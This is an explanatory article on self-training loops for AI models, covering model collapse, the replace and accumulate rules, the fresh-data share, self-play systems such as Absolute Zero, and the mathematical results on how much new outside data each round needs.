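# How much new outside data a self-training AI model needs to keep improving

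## Self-training loops and what counts as outside data

A self-training loop trains an AI model in repeated rounds, at least partly on data that the model or an earlier version of it generated. In a typical round, the model writes thousands of maths problems with solutions, a check removes the bad ones, and the model trains on the rest and then writes the next batch. Developers are interested in these loops because language models need enormous amounts of text. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and its third on 15 trillion, as Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues note in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). Yu, Mou and colleagues warn in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) that most good sources of human text are running out.

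A model that generated its own training data would avoid the data shortage. But a model trained only on its own output might stop learning anything new, or lose some of what it had already learned. Researchers have therefore tried to find out whether self-training requires a continuing supply of outside information and, if so, how much and what kind.

### Ordinary training, and a round of self-training

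A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Multiplying the probabilities of a text's tokens gives the probability of the whole text: p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … In pre-training, developers run the model over a huge body of text and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. This produces a base model, which post-training then shapes for use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the main post-training methods: supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which has the model produce outputs and makes those that earn a reward more probable. The reward may come from people's preferences. For maths and code, it can come from an automatic check of the answer, and the method is then called reinforcement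 learning with verifiable rewards.

Self-training can enter at either stage, and it takes two rather different forms.

In one kind of self-training loop, researchers retrain a generator on its own samples. Gerstgrasser and colleagues first trained small language models on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. They then sampled a new collection of the same size from the trained model, trained a newly initialised model on it, and repeated the process. They did not check the stories for quality, so the second model was trained to imitate the first model's small errors. Early studies of such loops named this growing drift from the true data distribution "model collapse", in which rare cases usually disappear first.

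The other form is reinforcement learning on tasks the model sets itself, often called self-play, in which one role (the proposer) invents tasks and another (the solver) attempts them. The clearest example is *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which builds its tasks from short Python programs. The model writes a program and an input, and an executor, which runs code and returns its actual output, runs the pair twice to check that the output stays the same. The solver then sees part of the program, input and output, and has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or write a program that fits a handful of input-output pairs. A correct answer earns the solver a reward of 1. The proposer earns nothing if the solver always or never succeeds. Otherwise it earns 1 − s, where s is the solver's average success rate on the task, so a task that the solver gets right one time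 in four earns the proposer 0.75.

Retraining on a model's unfiltered outputs pulls the next model towards the average of those outputs, including their errors. Reinforcement learning pulls the model towards the attempts that passed a check, which may be much better than average. Results about one method therefore can't be assumed to apply to the other.

### Replace, accumulate and the fresh share

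Synthetic data is data that a model in the loop generated. External data, such as human text or records of real events, comes from outside the loop. Fresh data is external data that no earlier round has used.

How a loop handles its old data also matters. Under the replace rule, each round trains only on the newest data and discards the rest. Under the accumulate rule, each round trains on everything gathered so far, including the original external data. Some loops mix the two rules. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (Alemohammad, Humayun and colleagues, 2024) defines one that keeps a fixed set of real data in every round but pairs it only with the latest synthetic batch. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) gives the general recipe, in which a round's training set can draw on the original data, fresh data, and the generated data of this and all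 earlier rounds.

The fresh share, f, is the fraction of a round's new data that is fresh:

f = fresh items / (fresh items + newly generated items)

The value of f can differ from the share of human data in the whole training pool. Suppose a loop starts with 100,000 human-written items and keeps all its data, adding 10,000 new items a round, of which 500 are fresh. Then f is 0.05 in every round, but the human-written share of the pool is 52.5% after ten rounds and 14.5% after ninety, and continues to fall towards 5%. With no fresh items, f is 0, but half the pool is still human-written after ten rounds. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) expresses a round's training mixture as a weighted sum of the human data distribution and the model's own. The human weight in this formula equals f only if each round draws new human data. If every round reuses the same stored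 file, f is 0 whatever the weight.

### Hard cases

A loop that rereads one old web corpus every round uses external data, since people wrote the corpus, but none of it is fresh after the first complete pass. A larger corpus stays fresh for longer, so a loop that reads a thousand new documents per round from a corpus of a million has fresh data for a thousand rounds. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that a fixed corpus does not lift the limits of a closed loop, because the loop ends up training repeatedly on the same material. They also grant that a model can keep posing new and harder questions about a page it has already read. Those questions are synthetic but grounded. Grounding means tying generated tasks or answers to something outside the model, such as a document, an executed program or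 a checked proof. A loop with no fresh outside data (f = 0) may therefore still depend on something outside the model in every round.

A program's output on an invented input is harder to classify, because nobody wrote it and the model did not predict it. In one sense it contains nothing new, since the program and the input determine it completely, and a reader with unlimited computing time could have worked it out. Liu and colleagues point out that transforming a fixed source creates no new information in Claude Shannon's sense, the removal of uncertainty, but that a learner with limited computation can still find structure in the result that it could not see before. A model that would have guessed the wrong output can therefore learn from the right one. It is least misleading to count the output as an outside verdict and not as fresh data. Then f stays at 0, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues'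 description of their system as using no external data, although the loop is plainly not sealed off from the outside. A reading from a laboratory instrument does count as fresh data, because the world determines it, not the model's invention.

Labels from a stronger model are external because the teacher is outside the loop. Liu and colleagues class such training as distillation, not self-evolution, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art because it requires a better model to exist already. The student's gains may be real and inexpensive, but they are not evidence that a loop can improve a model without outside help. External data also need not come from humans. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories collection, which serves as the original, real data in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment.

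A seed set that a loop uses only once is fresh in the round it enters, and f is 0 from then on. The seed in *Absolute Zero* was a single trivial program that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say that the loop could have started without it. Larger seed sets can make the generated tasks more varied. Yu and colleagues took 175 human-chosen instructions, had models generate 1,000 queries under each of several conditions, and measured variety with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct kinds of item in a set. The most varied model without seeds scored 12.0. Prompting with the whole seed set gave 29.1, compared with 20.0 for the seeds themselves. The experiment involved no training, so it shows how seeds affect the variety of tasks but not what a model would learn from them.

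Researchers usually don't count the largest source of outside data, the text used to pre-train the base model. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts a proposer and a solver from one base model with no outside tasks or labels, and calls this "zero data". But that base model was pre-trained on a vast body of human text, so "zero" refers only to the outside data added after the loop begins.

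### Material and verdicts

Outside input can give a model new things to practise on, and it can determine which answers are right. Human text does both in pre-training, because the model practises predicting what comes next in each passage, and the passage itself contains the answer. In self-training, the two can be supplied separately.

*Absolute Zero* takes verdicts on its answers from outside, but not its questions. *R-Zero* takes neither from outside, and treats the most common answer among the solver's own attempts as correct. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares both with SPICE, a system that draws its questions and the answers to them from the same documents. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes a method that starts from a stock of unlabelled questions and has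 the model check its own answers, so only the questions come from outside.

A verifier is anything that judges whether a generated item is correct, such as a person, another model, a code executor or a proof checker. Chen and colleagues use the word only for checks that come with a guarantee, and call the others judges. They rank sources of verdicts from formal proof checkers down to a model's opinion of its own work, and observe that demonstrated self-improvement follows this ranking. The pattern is suggestive, but strong checkers exist mainly for maths and code, and those subjects may suit self-training for other reasons too.

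Alemohammad and colleagues count verifiers, outside guidance during generation and fresh real data as external information, and report that each has kept a loop from degrading. They may be interchangeable for that purpose, but not for learning. A proof checker can reject a false proof but can't introduce a branch of mathematics that the proposer doesn't touch, whereas a new textbook can introduce the branch without checking the model's own attempts at the exercises. A checker can also return any number of verdicts without adding any text, so f measures the supply of material but not the supply of verdicts.

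### Three outcomes

A study of a self-training loop may test whether the model avoids getting worse, ends up better than it started, or keeps improving. These outcomes are easy to confuse. The scores below are invented, and each run starts at 50 on the same test.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Run B | 50 | 55 | 58 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
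| Run C | 50 | 53 | 56 | 59 | 62 | 65 | 68 |
| Run D | 50 | 55 | 58 | 56 | 52 | 47 | 43 |

Run B never gets worse and finishes nine points up, but it fails the third test because its score stops changing after round 3. Run A passes only the first test. Run C is the only one that passes all three, and it does so only as far as round 6. A researcher who stopped at round 2 would have ranked B and D equal and put both ahead of C.

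Real runs follow this pattern. Yu, Mou and colleagues report that the score of a maths model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) rose from 45.3 to 50.6 by its third round, after which more self-training added little or did harm. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that the score of a 4-billion-parameter model trained with *R-Zero* fell from 49.1 to 42.9 between rounds three and five. The paper's own method kept improving through all five rounds, but the results don't show whether it would have continued to improve after that.

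The first outcome has a strict and a loose version. Alemohammad and colleagues say that a loop *prevents* degradation if later models stay at least as close to the real data distribution as the first model was, and *mitigates* it if later models are worse than the first but the damage stays within some bound. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count bounded error as avoiding collapse. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse across 28 publications and traced one dispute to this difference. The dispute concerned an image experiment in which the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues interpreted the same figure as showing that collapse had been avoided.

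Whether a model has improved depends on its intended use, so the choice of score matters as much as the number of training rounds. An average score can hold steady while performance on rare cases gets worse. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) describes a "self-improvement reversal", in which a model solves more problems on its first try while its answers become less varied and it does worse on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

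### Where the evidence comes from

Mathematical proofs can cover infinitely many rounds of a self-training loop, which experiments cannot, but they deal with models simple enough to analyse, such as linear regression. Retraining experiments use real neural networks, and researchers can change the rule for choosing each round's training data while keeping everything else fixed. But the networks are often tiny (Gerstgrasser and colleagues' language models had 9 to 125 million parameters), and Schaeffer and colleagues object that many of these studies delete all the old data each round, which developers have no reason to do.

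Self-play experiments measure skill directly, rather than resemblance to a data distribution. They tend to be short and to concentrate on maths and code, where answers are easy to check. The most impressive sustained gains come from large game-playing and theorem-proving systems. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned partly from human games, and its successor AlphaZero reached superhuman play without any. But board games have complete rules and a definite result. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that language tasks often have neither a well-defined environment nor a reliable automatic check.

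AI developers' own practices provide evidence at the scale that matters most, but outsiders see only what companies choose to publish. A company that keeps buying human data evidently thinks it is worth the money, but it seldom trains the same model without that data to find out whether the self-training loop would have stalled.

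## Proofs about loops that receive no new data after the first round

The standard example in proofs about self-training is a loop that learns a bell curve, also called a Gaussian or normal distribution. A Gaussian has two parameters, the mean, which sets its centre, and the variance, which measures its spread as the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose a researcher takes n measurements of a quantity that follows a Gaussian with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². In round 1, the researcher fits a Gaussian to these measurements, and the fitted curve is the model. In each later round, the researcher fits a new Gaussian to n random numbers generated by the previous round's model. No new measurements are added, so the fresh share f is 0 from round 2 onward.

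### Replacing the data each round

Under the replace rule, each round fits only the n numbers that the previous model generated. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the data most probable. For a Gaussian, this means taking the sample's average as the mean, and the average squared distance from that average as the variance. The variance comes out slightly too small, because a sample's average lies closer to the sample's own points than the true mean does. The expected shortfall is exactly one part in n, and it recurs every round:

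E[σₜ²] = σ₀² (1 − 1/n)ᵗ

Here t is the number of rounds and E means the average over many runs of the loop. With n = 100, about 90% of the variance is left after ten rounds, 37% after 100, and under 1% after 500.

Meanwhile the mean wanders. The average of n draws misses the centre of the distribution they came from by a random amount, whose variance is that distribution's own variance divided by n. The next round starts from the missed centre and misses again. Each miss is as likely to go up as down, whatever happened before, so the expected squared errors add:

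E[(μₜ − μ₀)²] = σ₀²/n + E[σ₁²]/n + … + E[σₜ₋₁²]/n = σ₀² [1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵗ]

The steps shrink along with the variance, so the error levels off at σ₀². With n = 100, that is a hundred times the error of the first fit. The model's distribution ends as a narrow spike, typically about one original standard deviation from the true centre. The two formulas always add up to σ₀², so the error in the model's centre grows by the same amount that its variance shrinks.

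Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved a well-known version of this result using the unbiased variance estimate, which divides by n − 1. The expected variance then stays at σ₀², and the error of the mean grows without limit as tσ₀²/n. They also proved that the variance goes to zero with probability 1. Both results can hold, as a repeated bet shows. If a stake rises or falls by 10% with equal chance in each round, its expected value stays the same, but one rise and one fall leave it at 99% of where it began. Almost every such stake shrinks towards zero, while a few very large ones keep the average up.

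The same paper also covers a finite list of possible outcomes, which is closer to text. Each model copies the frequencies in its sample, so an outcome missing from one sample gets probability zero and can never return. In a sample of 100, an outcome with a true probability of one in a thousand has a 90% chance of vanishing in the first round. Eventually only one outcome remains, and each outcome's chance of being the last one left equals its original probability. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare outcomes early model collapse. They call it late model collapse when the distribution barely resembles the original, often with much less variance.

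How soon this matters depends on n. The Gaussian's expected variance halves about every 0.7n rounds, so a loop that draws a million numbers a round would take about 700,000 rounds to lose half of it. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) has a similar result for the Poisson distribution, a model of counts such as phone calls per hour. The estimated rate eventually falls to zero, and the time this takes grows only in proportion to n. With large batches, variance therefore disappears very slowly, but rare outcomes can disappear much sooner. Even in a batch of a million, an outcome with a probability of one in ten million has a 90% chance of dropping out in round 1.

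### Keeping everything

Under accumulate, round t fits all tn numbers gathered so far, including the original measurements. The new batch scatters around the previous mean, and it makes up only 1/t of the pool. The fitted mean therefore moves by only 1/t of the new batch's sampling error:

μₜ = μₜ₋₁ + (sampling error of batch t) / t

Squaring turns the 1/t into 1/t². If the variance stays close to σ₀², the expected squared error of the mean is

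E[(μₜ − μ₀)²] ≈ (σ₀²/n) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, and the variance stays close to σ₀². Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Collapse or Thrive?* that round t multiplies the expected variance by exactly 1 − 1/(nt²), whereas under replace, each round multiplies it by 1 − 1/n. As the rounds continue, the expected variance approaches a fraction sin(π/√n) / (π/√n) of the original, which is 98.4% for n = 100 and 84% for n = 10.

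The table compares the two rules for n = 100 under maximum likelihood. It gives the error of the mean as a multiple of the error after round 1.

| Rounds | Replace: variance left | Replace: error of the mean | Accumulate: variance left | Accumulate: error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 1.0 | 99.0% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 9.6 | 98.5% | 1.54 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 63.4 | 98.4% | 1.63 |
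| 500 | 0.7% | 99.3 | 98.4% | 1.63 |
| Limit | 0% | 100 | 98.4% | 1.64 |

By round 500 the real measurements make up 0.2% of the pool, yet the model has hardly changed since round 10. The generated batches far outnumber the real measurements, but they are noisy copies of what the pool already contained, so the pool's average stays close to that of the real measurements.

Still, every term in the sum is positive, so the error rises in every round. In Alemohammad and colleagues' terms, accumulating data mitigates the damage but does not prevent it. The model passes the loose version of the first test (not getting worse) and fails the other two. In *Learning from Synthetic Data*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) found the same limit of π²/6 for the mean of almost any distribution. They also noted that a researcher who ignored all the synthetic data and kept the first estimate would hold the error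 at 1, and so do better than one who pooled everything. If every batch had been real, the error would have fallen to 1/t.

### From bell curves to regression and beyond

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the corresponding result for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs. The real labels equal the true weighted sum plus random noise of variance σ². Round 1 fits the weights to n real examples. The fitted model then relabels the same n sets of inputs, with new noise of the same size, and the next round trains either on the new labels alone or on all the labels so far. The expected test error, leaving out the noise that no model could predict, is

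replace: σ²d / (n − d − 1) · t

accumulate: σ²d / (n − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + … + 1/t²)

The replace formula comes from earlier work by Elvis Dohmatob and others, while the accumulate formula is new. Both assume uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and at least d + 2 examples. With ten inputs, 111 examples and noise of variance 1, the error rises over twenty rounds from 0.1 to 2.0 under replace and to 0.16 under accumulate.

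An accumulating loop also trains on more and more data, which might explain its advantage. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore considered a loop that discards its old data but generates t times as many examples in round t as in the first, to match the size of the accumulated pool. Its error still grows without limit, but only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, reaching about 7.5 times the starting error after a thousand. The supplement to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* similarly concludes that, for the Gaussian, a loop that discards its data can keep the error finite only if its batches grow faster than linearly, perhaps with the square of the round number. Keeping the old data achieves this with batches of constant size.

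Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extended the constant from regression to exponential families. This large class includes the normal, binomial, Poisson and gamma distributions, as well as logistic regression, which predicts categories. For any fixed number of rounds, all these loops approach the same Gaussian process as n grows. Its error variance after t rounds is multiplied by t under replace and by the sum of 1/s² (for s from 1 to t) under accumulate. They express this as efficiency, the share of the original data that would give an equally accurate estimate if a researcher trained on it directly. After ten rounds of replace, efficiency is 10%. Under accumulate it never falls below 6/π², or about 61%, so even endless self-training is equivalent to losing at most about 39% of the original data.

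A practical drawback of accumulate is that each round takes more compute than the last. A hundred rounds require training on 5,050 batches in total, compared with 100 under replace. Dey and Donoho simulated a rule that needs less compute, which keeps all the data but trains each round on n items chosen at random from the pool. Over a hundred rounds, its error seemed to level off somewhat above π²/6, but they couldn't tell whether it had stopped rising or was still rising slowly.

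They also suggest that the theorem has some bearing on neural networks, because the last layer of a language model is a kind of logistic regression that turns internal features into probabilities for the next token. But their proof assumes that the distribution of the features is known and fixed. A language model learns its features from the same data, so errors in a generated batch can alter the features too, and the theorem doesn't cover that.

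### When the original data don't protect the model

Dey and Donoho hold the number of rounds fixed while n grows, so the real share of the pool never approaches zero in their limit. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, removed this restriction. They studied maximum likelihood under accumulate for general families of distributions and proved that if n is at least a constant times roughly the fourth power of log t, then with high probability the parameters after round t lie within about 1/√n of the truth, however small the real share has become. Going from a thousand rounds to a million multiplies the required n by at most 16. The constant is unknown, so a developer can't use the theorem to calculate how many samples to generate.

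The core of the proof is the same calculation as for the Gaussian. Near the truth, round t moves the parameters by about 1/t times a random error that averages zero, and the variances of these steps sum to at most π²/6 times that of a single batch. The rest of the work is to show that the approximation stays good for the whole run. That requires some conditions:

- The true distribution belongs to the family that the model can represent.
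- The log-probability of each data point changes smoothly with the parameters.
- Every parameter has a detectable effect on the data.
- The set of possible outcomes is the same for all parameter values.

Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly satisfy their conditions, at least approximately. The third condition looks doubtful for large networks, because they often have many weights that can change with almost no effect on the output.

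Without such conditions, keeping the original data may not help at all. In the first counterexample, the true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. The model family can also put a little probability, set by a parameter α, on the interval from 2 to 3, partly as an extremely narrow, movable spike. The true α is 0, but the largest of n real samples falls slightly short of 1, and the family is built so that maximum likelihood then estimates α at about 1/(2n). This first model is excellent, but when it generates n samples, the chance that at least one lands between 2 and 3 is roughly one in five. If one does, the next fit can make that sample enormously probable by placing the spike on it and raising α. The second model is then far from the truth, even though half of its training data is real.

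This construction needs a different family for each n. A second one works for every n at once, but the collapse comes after a delay. The delay can grow as slowly as one likes with n, for instance in proportion to log log n, which is about 3 for a billion samples. Both examples are artificial, as Barzilai and Shamir acknowledge, and both depend on a tiny change in a parameter producing a drastically different model. They doubt that a counterexample could exist without this feature. The examples still disprove the general claim that a loop is safe as long as it keeps its original data and its training method works well on real data.

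Accumulate can also fail when the errors point in the same direction every time. The 1/t² terms come from random errors that partly cancel. If every generated batch instead misses by the same amount b in the same direction, accumulate moves the mean by b/t each round, and these shifts add up without limit because the sum of 1/t diverges. Kazdan and colleagues give an example with kernel density estimation, which models a distribution by placing a small bump on each data point. Drawing from such a model means picking a data point at random and adding jitter, so each generation is blurrier than the data behind it. With bumps of constant width, the blur grows without limit even under accumulate, though very slowly. If the bumps narrow as the pool grows, as is standard practice, the total blur stays finite. A language model that always slightly overproduces common phrases makes this kind of consistent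 error, so the π²/6 bound does not apply to it.

### Why these loops learn nothing new

The loop fails to improve for a more general reason than the arithmetic of 1/t². After round 1, everything in it depends only on the original data and on random numbers unrelated to the world, so no later pool can contain more information about μ₀ than the first one did. This holds for any model and any training method, under replace or accumulate, provided that nothing comes in from outside.

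Statisticians run a similar loop on purpose. The method in *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) starts from n observations, draws the next one from the model's own prediction, adds it to the data, and repeats this indefinitely. Each run converges to a somewhat different estimate. The spread of these final estimates over many runs measures uncertainty, and for a suitable choice of predictions it equals the standard Bayesian answer. In the Gaussian case with known variance, the final estimates scatter around the first estimate with a variance of about σ₀²/n, the same as the error variance of that first estimate. The loop shows how much uncertainty the original data left, but it can't reduce that uncertainty.

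A loop that receives no new information can still improve, because the first model may have made poor use of its data. Kazdan and colleagues point out that a kernel estimate with bumps that are too narrow can get better for a while, as accumulating blur brings it closer to the ideal width, before further blur makes it worse. This loop beats its starting point with f = 0, but the gain is a one-off correction, no larger than a well-chosen fit to the original data would have achieved immediately. The possible gain could be large for a language model, because its pre-training text contains far more than it can readily use and, as Liu and colleagues argue, a learner with limited computation can gain from reworking material it already has. The Gaussian cannot gain in this way, because its first fit already extracts all the information in the sample about its two parameters.

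The proofs also depend on a simple setting. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) notes that theorems about stable loops typically assume a parametric model, one with a fixed list of parameters. They also assume that the true distribution never changes, but a language model that stopped receiving new text would fall behind events even if it had copied the old distribution perfectly. Finally, the proofs require f to be exactly zero. Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, shows that the long-run behaviour is different if an external source contributes any samples at all.

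The most important assumption is that nobody checks or selects the samples. Dey and Donoho call both rules pessimistic because they give a bad sample the same weight as a good one, and Barzilai and Shamir explicitly exclude any corrective signal. The whole derivation assumes that each batch errs in a random direction. Discarding the worse samples would give the steps a consistent direction, which could be towards the truth if the selection drew on knowledge of it. *Absolute Zero* breaks the assumption in every round because an executor judges every answer. Neither the guarantee of bounded error nor the argument against improvement applies to such a loop.

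## Proofs about how much new data each round needs

A self-training loop that receives some fresh data in every round can in principle keep getting closer to the truth. The amount it needs depends heavily on whether it keeps its old data and whether anyone can tell the fresh items from the generated ones.

### Discarding the old data

In *From Collapse to Improvement*, Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026) analysed a very simple language model with a single fixed context. It estimates the probability of each possible next token as that token's frequency in the training batch. The first model trains on n₀ real tokens. In every later round, each token in the new batch comes from the true distribution with probability f, and otherwise from the previous model. The next model trains on this batch, in which the real tokens are not labelled, and the batch is then discarded.

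Let Rₜ be the model's expected squared error after round t, R₀ the error of the first model, and nₜ the size of the batch. Bakshi and Chakraborty showed that

Rₜ = (n₀/nₜ) R₀ + ((nₜ − 1)/nₜ) (1 − f)² Rₜ₋₁

The first term is the sampling error in any batch of nₜ tokens, even an entirely real one. The second is what remains of the previous model's error. Only a share 1 − f of the batch comes from that model, so its error is multiplied by 1 − f and its squared error by (1 − f)².

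If every batch has the same size n, the new error and the inherited error eventually balance at

R∞ = R₀ / (1 − ((n − 1)/n)(1 − f)²)

With f = 0 this gives nR₀, which agrees with the hundredfold error of the Gaussian loop at n = 100. For any positive f, the limit hardly depends on n once n is large:

| Fresh share f | Long-run error (multiple of R₀) | Rounds until half of the rise has happened |
|---|---|---|
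| 1 | 1 | no rise |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 35 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 347 |

When f is small, the long-run error is about R₀/(2f). Because this error stays bounded, the loop passes the loose version of the first test, but at constant batch size no later model is better than the first.

The comparison with R₀ is harsh because the first model had n real tokens and each later round gets only about fn. For large n, the formula gives the same error as training on f(2 − f)n real tokens. With n = 1,000 and f = 0.1, each round brings 100 fresh tokens, but the model is as accurate as if it had trained on 190 real ones. The extra 90 come from the generated tokens, which preserve some information from earlier rounds' real tokens even though those tokens are gone.

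Filtering out the generated tokens can therefore make this loop worse. A perfect filter would leave 100 tokens per round and raise the long-run error from 5.3 to 10 times R₀. Bakshi and Chakraborty note that a filter raises the fresh share but shrinks the batch. Suppose a classifier rejects 10% of the real tokens and accepts 10% of the generated ones. It raises f from 0.1 to 0.5 but keeps only 18% of the batch, and by their formulas the long-run error rises to about 7.4 times R₀. If the developer collects enough extra data to refill the batch, the error falls to 1.3 times R₀ instead.

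### Larger batches

At constant batch size, the loop cannot improve because each round adds R₀ of new sampling error. If the batches grow without limit, the new error added per round goes to zero, while each round multiplies the error left from earlier rounds by (1 − f)². Any fixed f above zero then drives the total error to zero, however slowly the batches grow, which gives the third outcome, continuing improvement.

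If fresh items make up a fixed share of a growing batch, their number grows too, so such a loop does not use less new data over time. The recursion implies that the error cannot go to zero if the number of fresh items per round stays below a fixed limit. The loop's accuracy corresponds to somewhere between one and two rounds' worth of fresh items, so that amount has to keep rising for the error to approach zero.

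The share of fresh data can shrink from round to round. Bakshi and Chakraborty proved that the error goes to zero if the fresh shares add up to infinity over the rounds and the sum of 1/nₜ is finite, where nₜ is the batch size in round t. For example, a fresh share of 1/t with batches of t² items meets both conditions. By round 100, the fresh share has fallen to 1%, but the batch has grown to 10,000 items, so 100 are fresh.

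They simulated a 50-token version for 200 rounds, repeating each run 100 times. With f fixed at 0.1, the error went towards zero under every schedule of growing batch sizes. With f shrinking as 1/√t or 1/t, batches that grew as t² were enough. With f shrinking as 1/t², no schedule sent the error towards zero, although batches that grew as t³ brought it below its starting value, R₀. The pattern also held for Gaussians, mixtures of Gaussians and logistic regression, which the theorem doesn't cover. Errors rose a little at first and then fell steadily if the number of fresh items per round grew, but they did not go to zero if that number stayed constant.

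### Keeping everything, real and generated alike

A loop that keeps its old data doesn't need growing batches. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies such a loop, which estimates the mean and covariance of a Gaussian in any number of dimensions. Each new item is real with probability f and otherwise comes from the current model. The loop pools all the items and treats them alike, much like a developer who scrapes the web without knowing which pages a model wrote.

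Let wₜ be the new batch's share of the pool after it has been added. The pool's mean moves a fraction wₜ of the way towards the batch's mean. If the current mean is off by δₜ, the new batch is centred only (1 − fₜ)δₜ from the truth, because its fresh items are centred on the truth itself. So

δₜ₊₁ = (1 − fₜwₜ) δₜ + wₜ · (sampling error of the new batch)

With equal batches wₜ is about 1/t, so the variances of the sampling errors add up to a finite total, as they do without fresh data. Whether old errors fade away depends on the factors 1 − fₜwₜ. Their product goes to zero exactly when

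f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + … = ∞

Turgeman and Tirer proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the estimated mean, the estimated covariance and the fitted distribution each to converge to the true one.

If all batches are the same size and a fixed share f of each is fresh data, the sum is roughly f · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite. Any fixed share, even one item in a million, is therefore enough in the long run.

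A share that shrinks to zero may or may not be enough. If f = 1/log t, the terms are about 1/(t log t). Their sum grows like log log t, which is extremely slow but has no upper limit, so the loop converges. The squared error falls roughly as 1/(log t)², so halving the squared error reached at round one million would take until about round 300 million.

If f = 1/√t, the terms are about 1/t^1.5 and add up to no more than about 2.6. This loop stops short of the truth, even though the number of fresh items it receives grows without limit. With batches of ten, about 20,000 fresh items arrive in the first million rounds. Anyone who could pick out the fresh items could estimate the mean to any precision, given enough rounds. But by then the pool contains about 500 generated items for every fresh one, and late arrivals hardly change the average.

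The criterion also explains an odd result in Bakshi and Chakraborty's simulations. With f shrinking as 1/t and batches growing as t², the error went to zero when the loop discarded its old data but apparently not when it kept them. If the loop keeps old data, each new batch makes up about 3/t of the pool, so the terms fₜwₜ are about 3/t² and have a finite sum. The old batches keep the estimate close to earlier errors, while the loop that discards them moves away from those errors.

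Turgeman and Tirer checked the theory on a four-dimensional Gaussian, starting with 20 real items and adding ten per round for 100,000 rounds, and averaged the results over 20,000 runs. The error kept falling when the fresh share f was 1/log t or any constant above zero, but it levelled off when f was 1/√t or 1/t.

### The cost of a small fresh share

Convergence in the limit may be of little use to a developer who runs ten rounds. In an accumulating loop with a constant fresh share, the pull of the fresh items shrinks an old error roughly in proportion to 1/tᶠ, and its square in proportion to 1/t²ᶠ. Averaging over a growing pool shrinks the sampling error's square in proportion to 1/t. Whichever of these is slower sets the overall pace, and they change places at f = 1/2. For a pool of N items, Turgeman and Tirer proved that the mean's expected squared error falls in proportion to

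- 1/N if f is above 1/2
- (log N)/N if f equals 1/2
- 1/N²ᶠ if f is below 1/2

When most of the items are fresh, the generated ones increase the amount of data needed by only a constant factor. When the fresh fraction f is below one half, the amount needed rises steeply, because halving the squared error requires a pool 2^(1/(2f)) times as large. That is four times as large at f = 0.25, 32 times at f = 0.1, and about 10¹⁵ times at f = 0.01. At f = 0.01 the model would in theory improve forever, but too slowly to distinguish from a plateau in practice.

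Self-training would look like a failure at first, because the squared error rises before it falls. In the four-dimensional example, it rises by 25% at f = 0.1 and by 62% at f = 0.01. The theory guarantees that the squared error never exceeds twice its starting value.

Turgeman and Tirer calculate that in an accumulating pool of a million items, with a fresh share between 5% and 10%, perfect detection of the generated items would increase the effective sample size about a thousandfold. A perfect filter does harm in the discarding loop, but an accumulating pool still contains all the earlier fresh items, so removing the generated ones loses nothing.

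Turgeman and Tirer also tested the predictions on a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn random noise into pictures. The training pool started with 5,000 real photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and grew by 5,000 images each round until it held 45,000. They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that an image-recognition network finds in real and generated pictures. A lower FID is better, and the first model scored 33.8.

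With only real images added, the FID fell to 9.7. With f = 0.75 it fell to 13.5, and with f = 0 it rose to 39.7, though the rise slowed in the last rounds. These three results fit the theory, which also predicts a slow but steady improvement with f = 0.25. Instead, the FID dropped by 6.8 points in the first two additions, to about 27, and was still above 27 at the end, although the number of real photographs in the pool had doubled in the meantime, from 7,500 to 15,000. A model trained on 15,000 real photographs alone scored 13.8.

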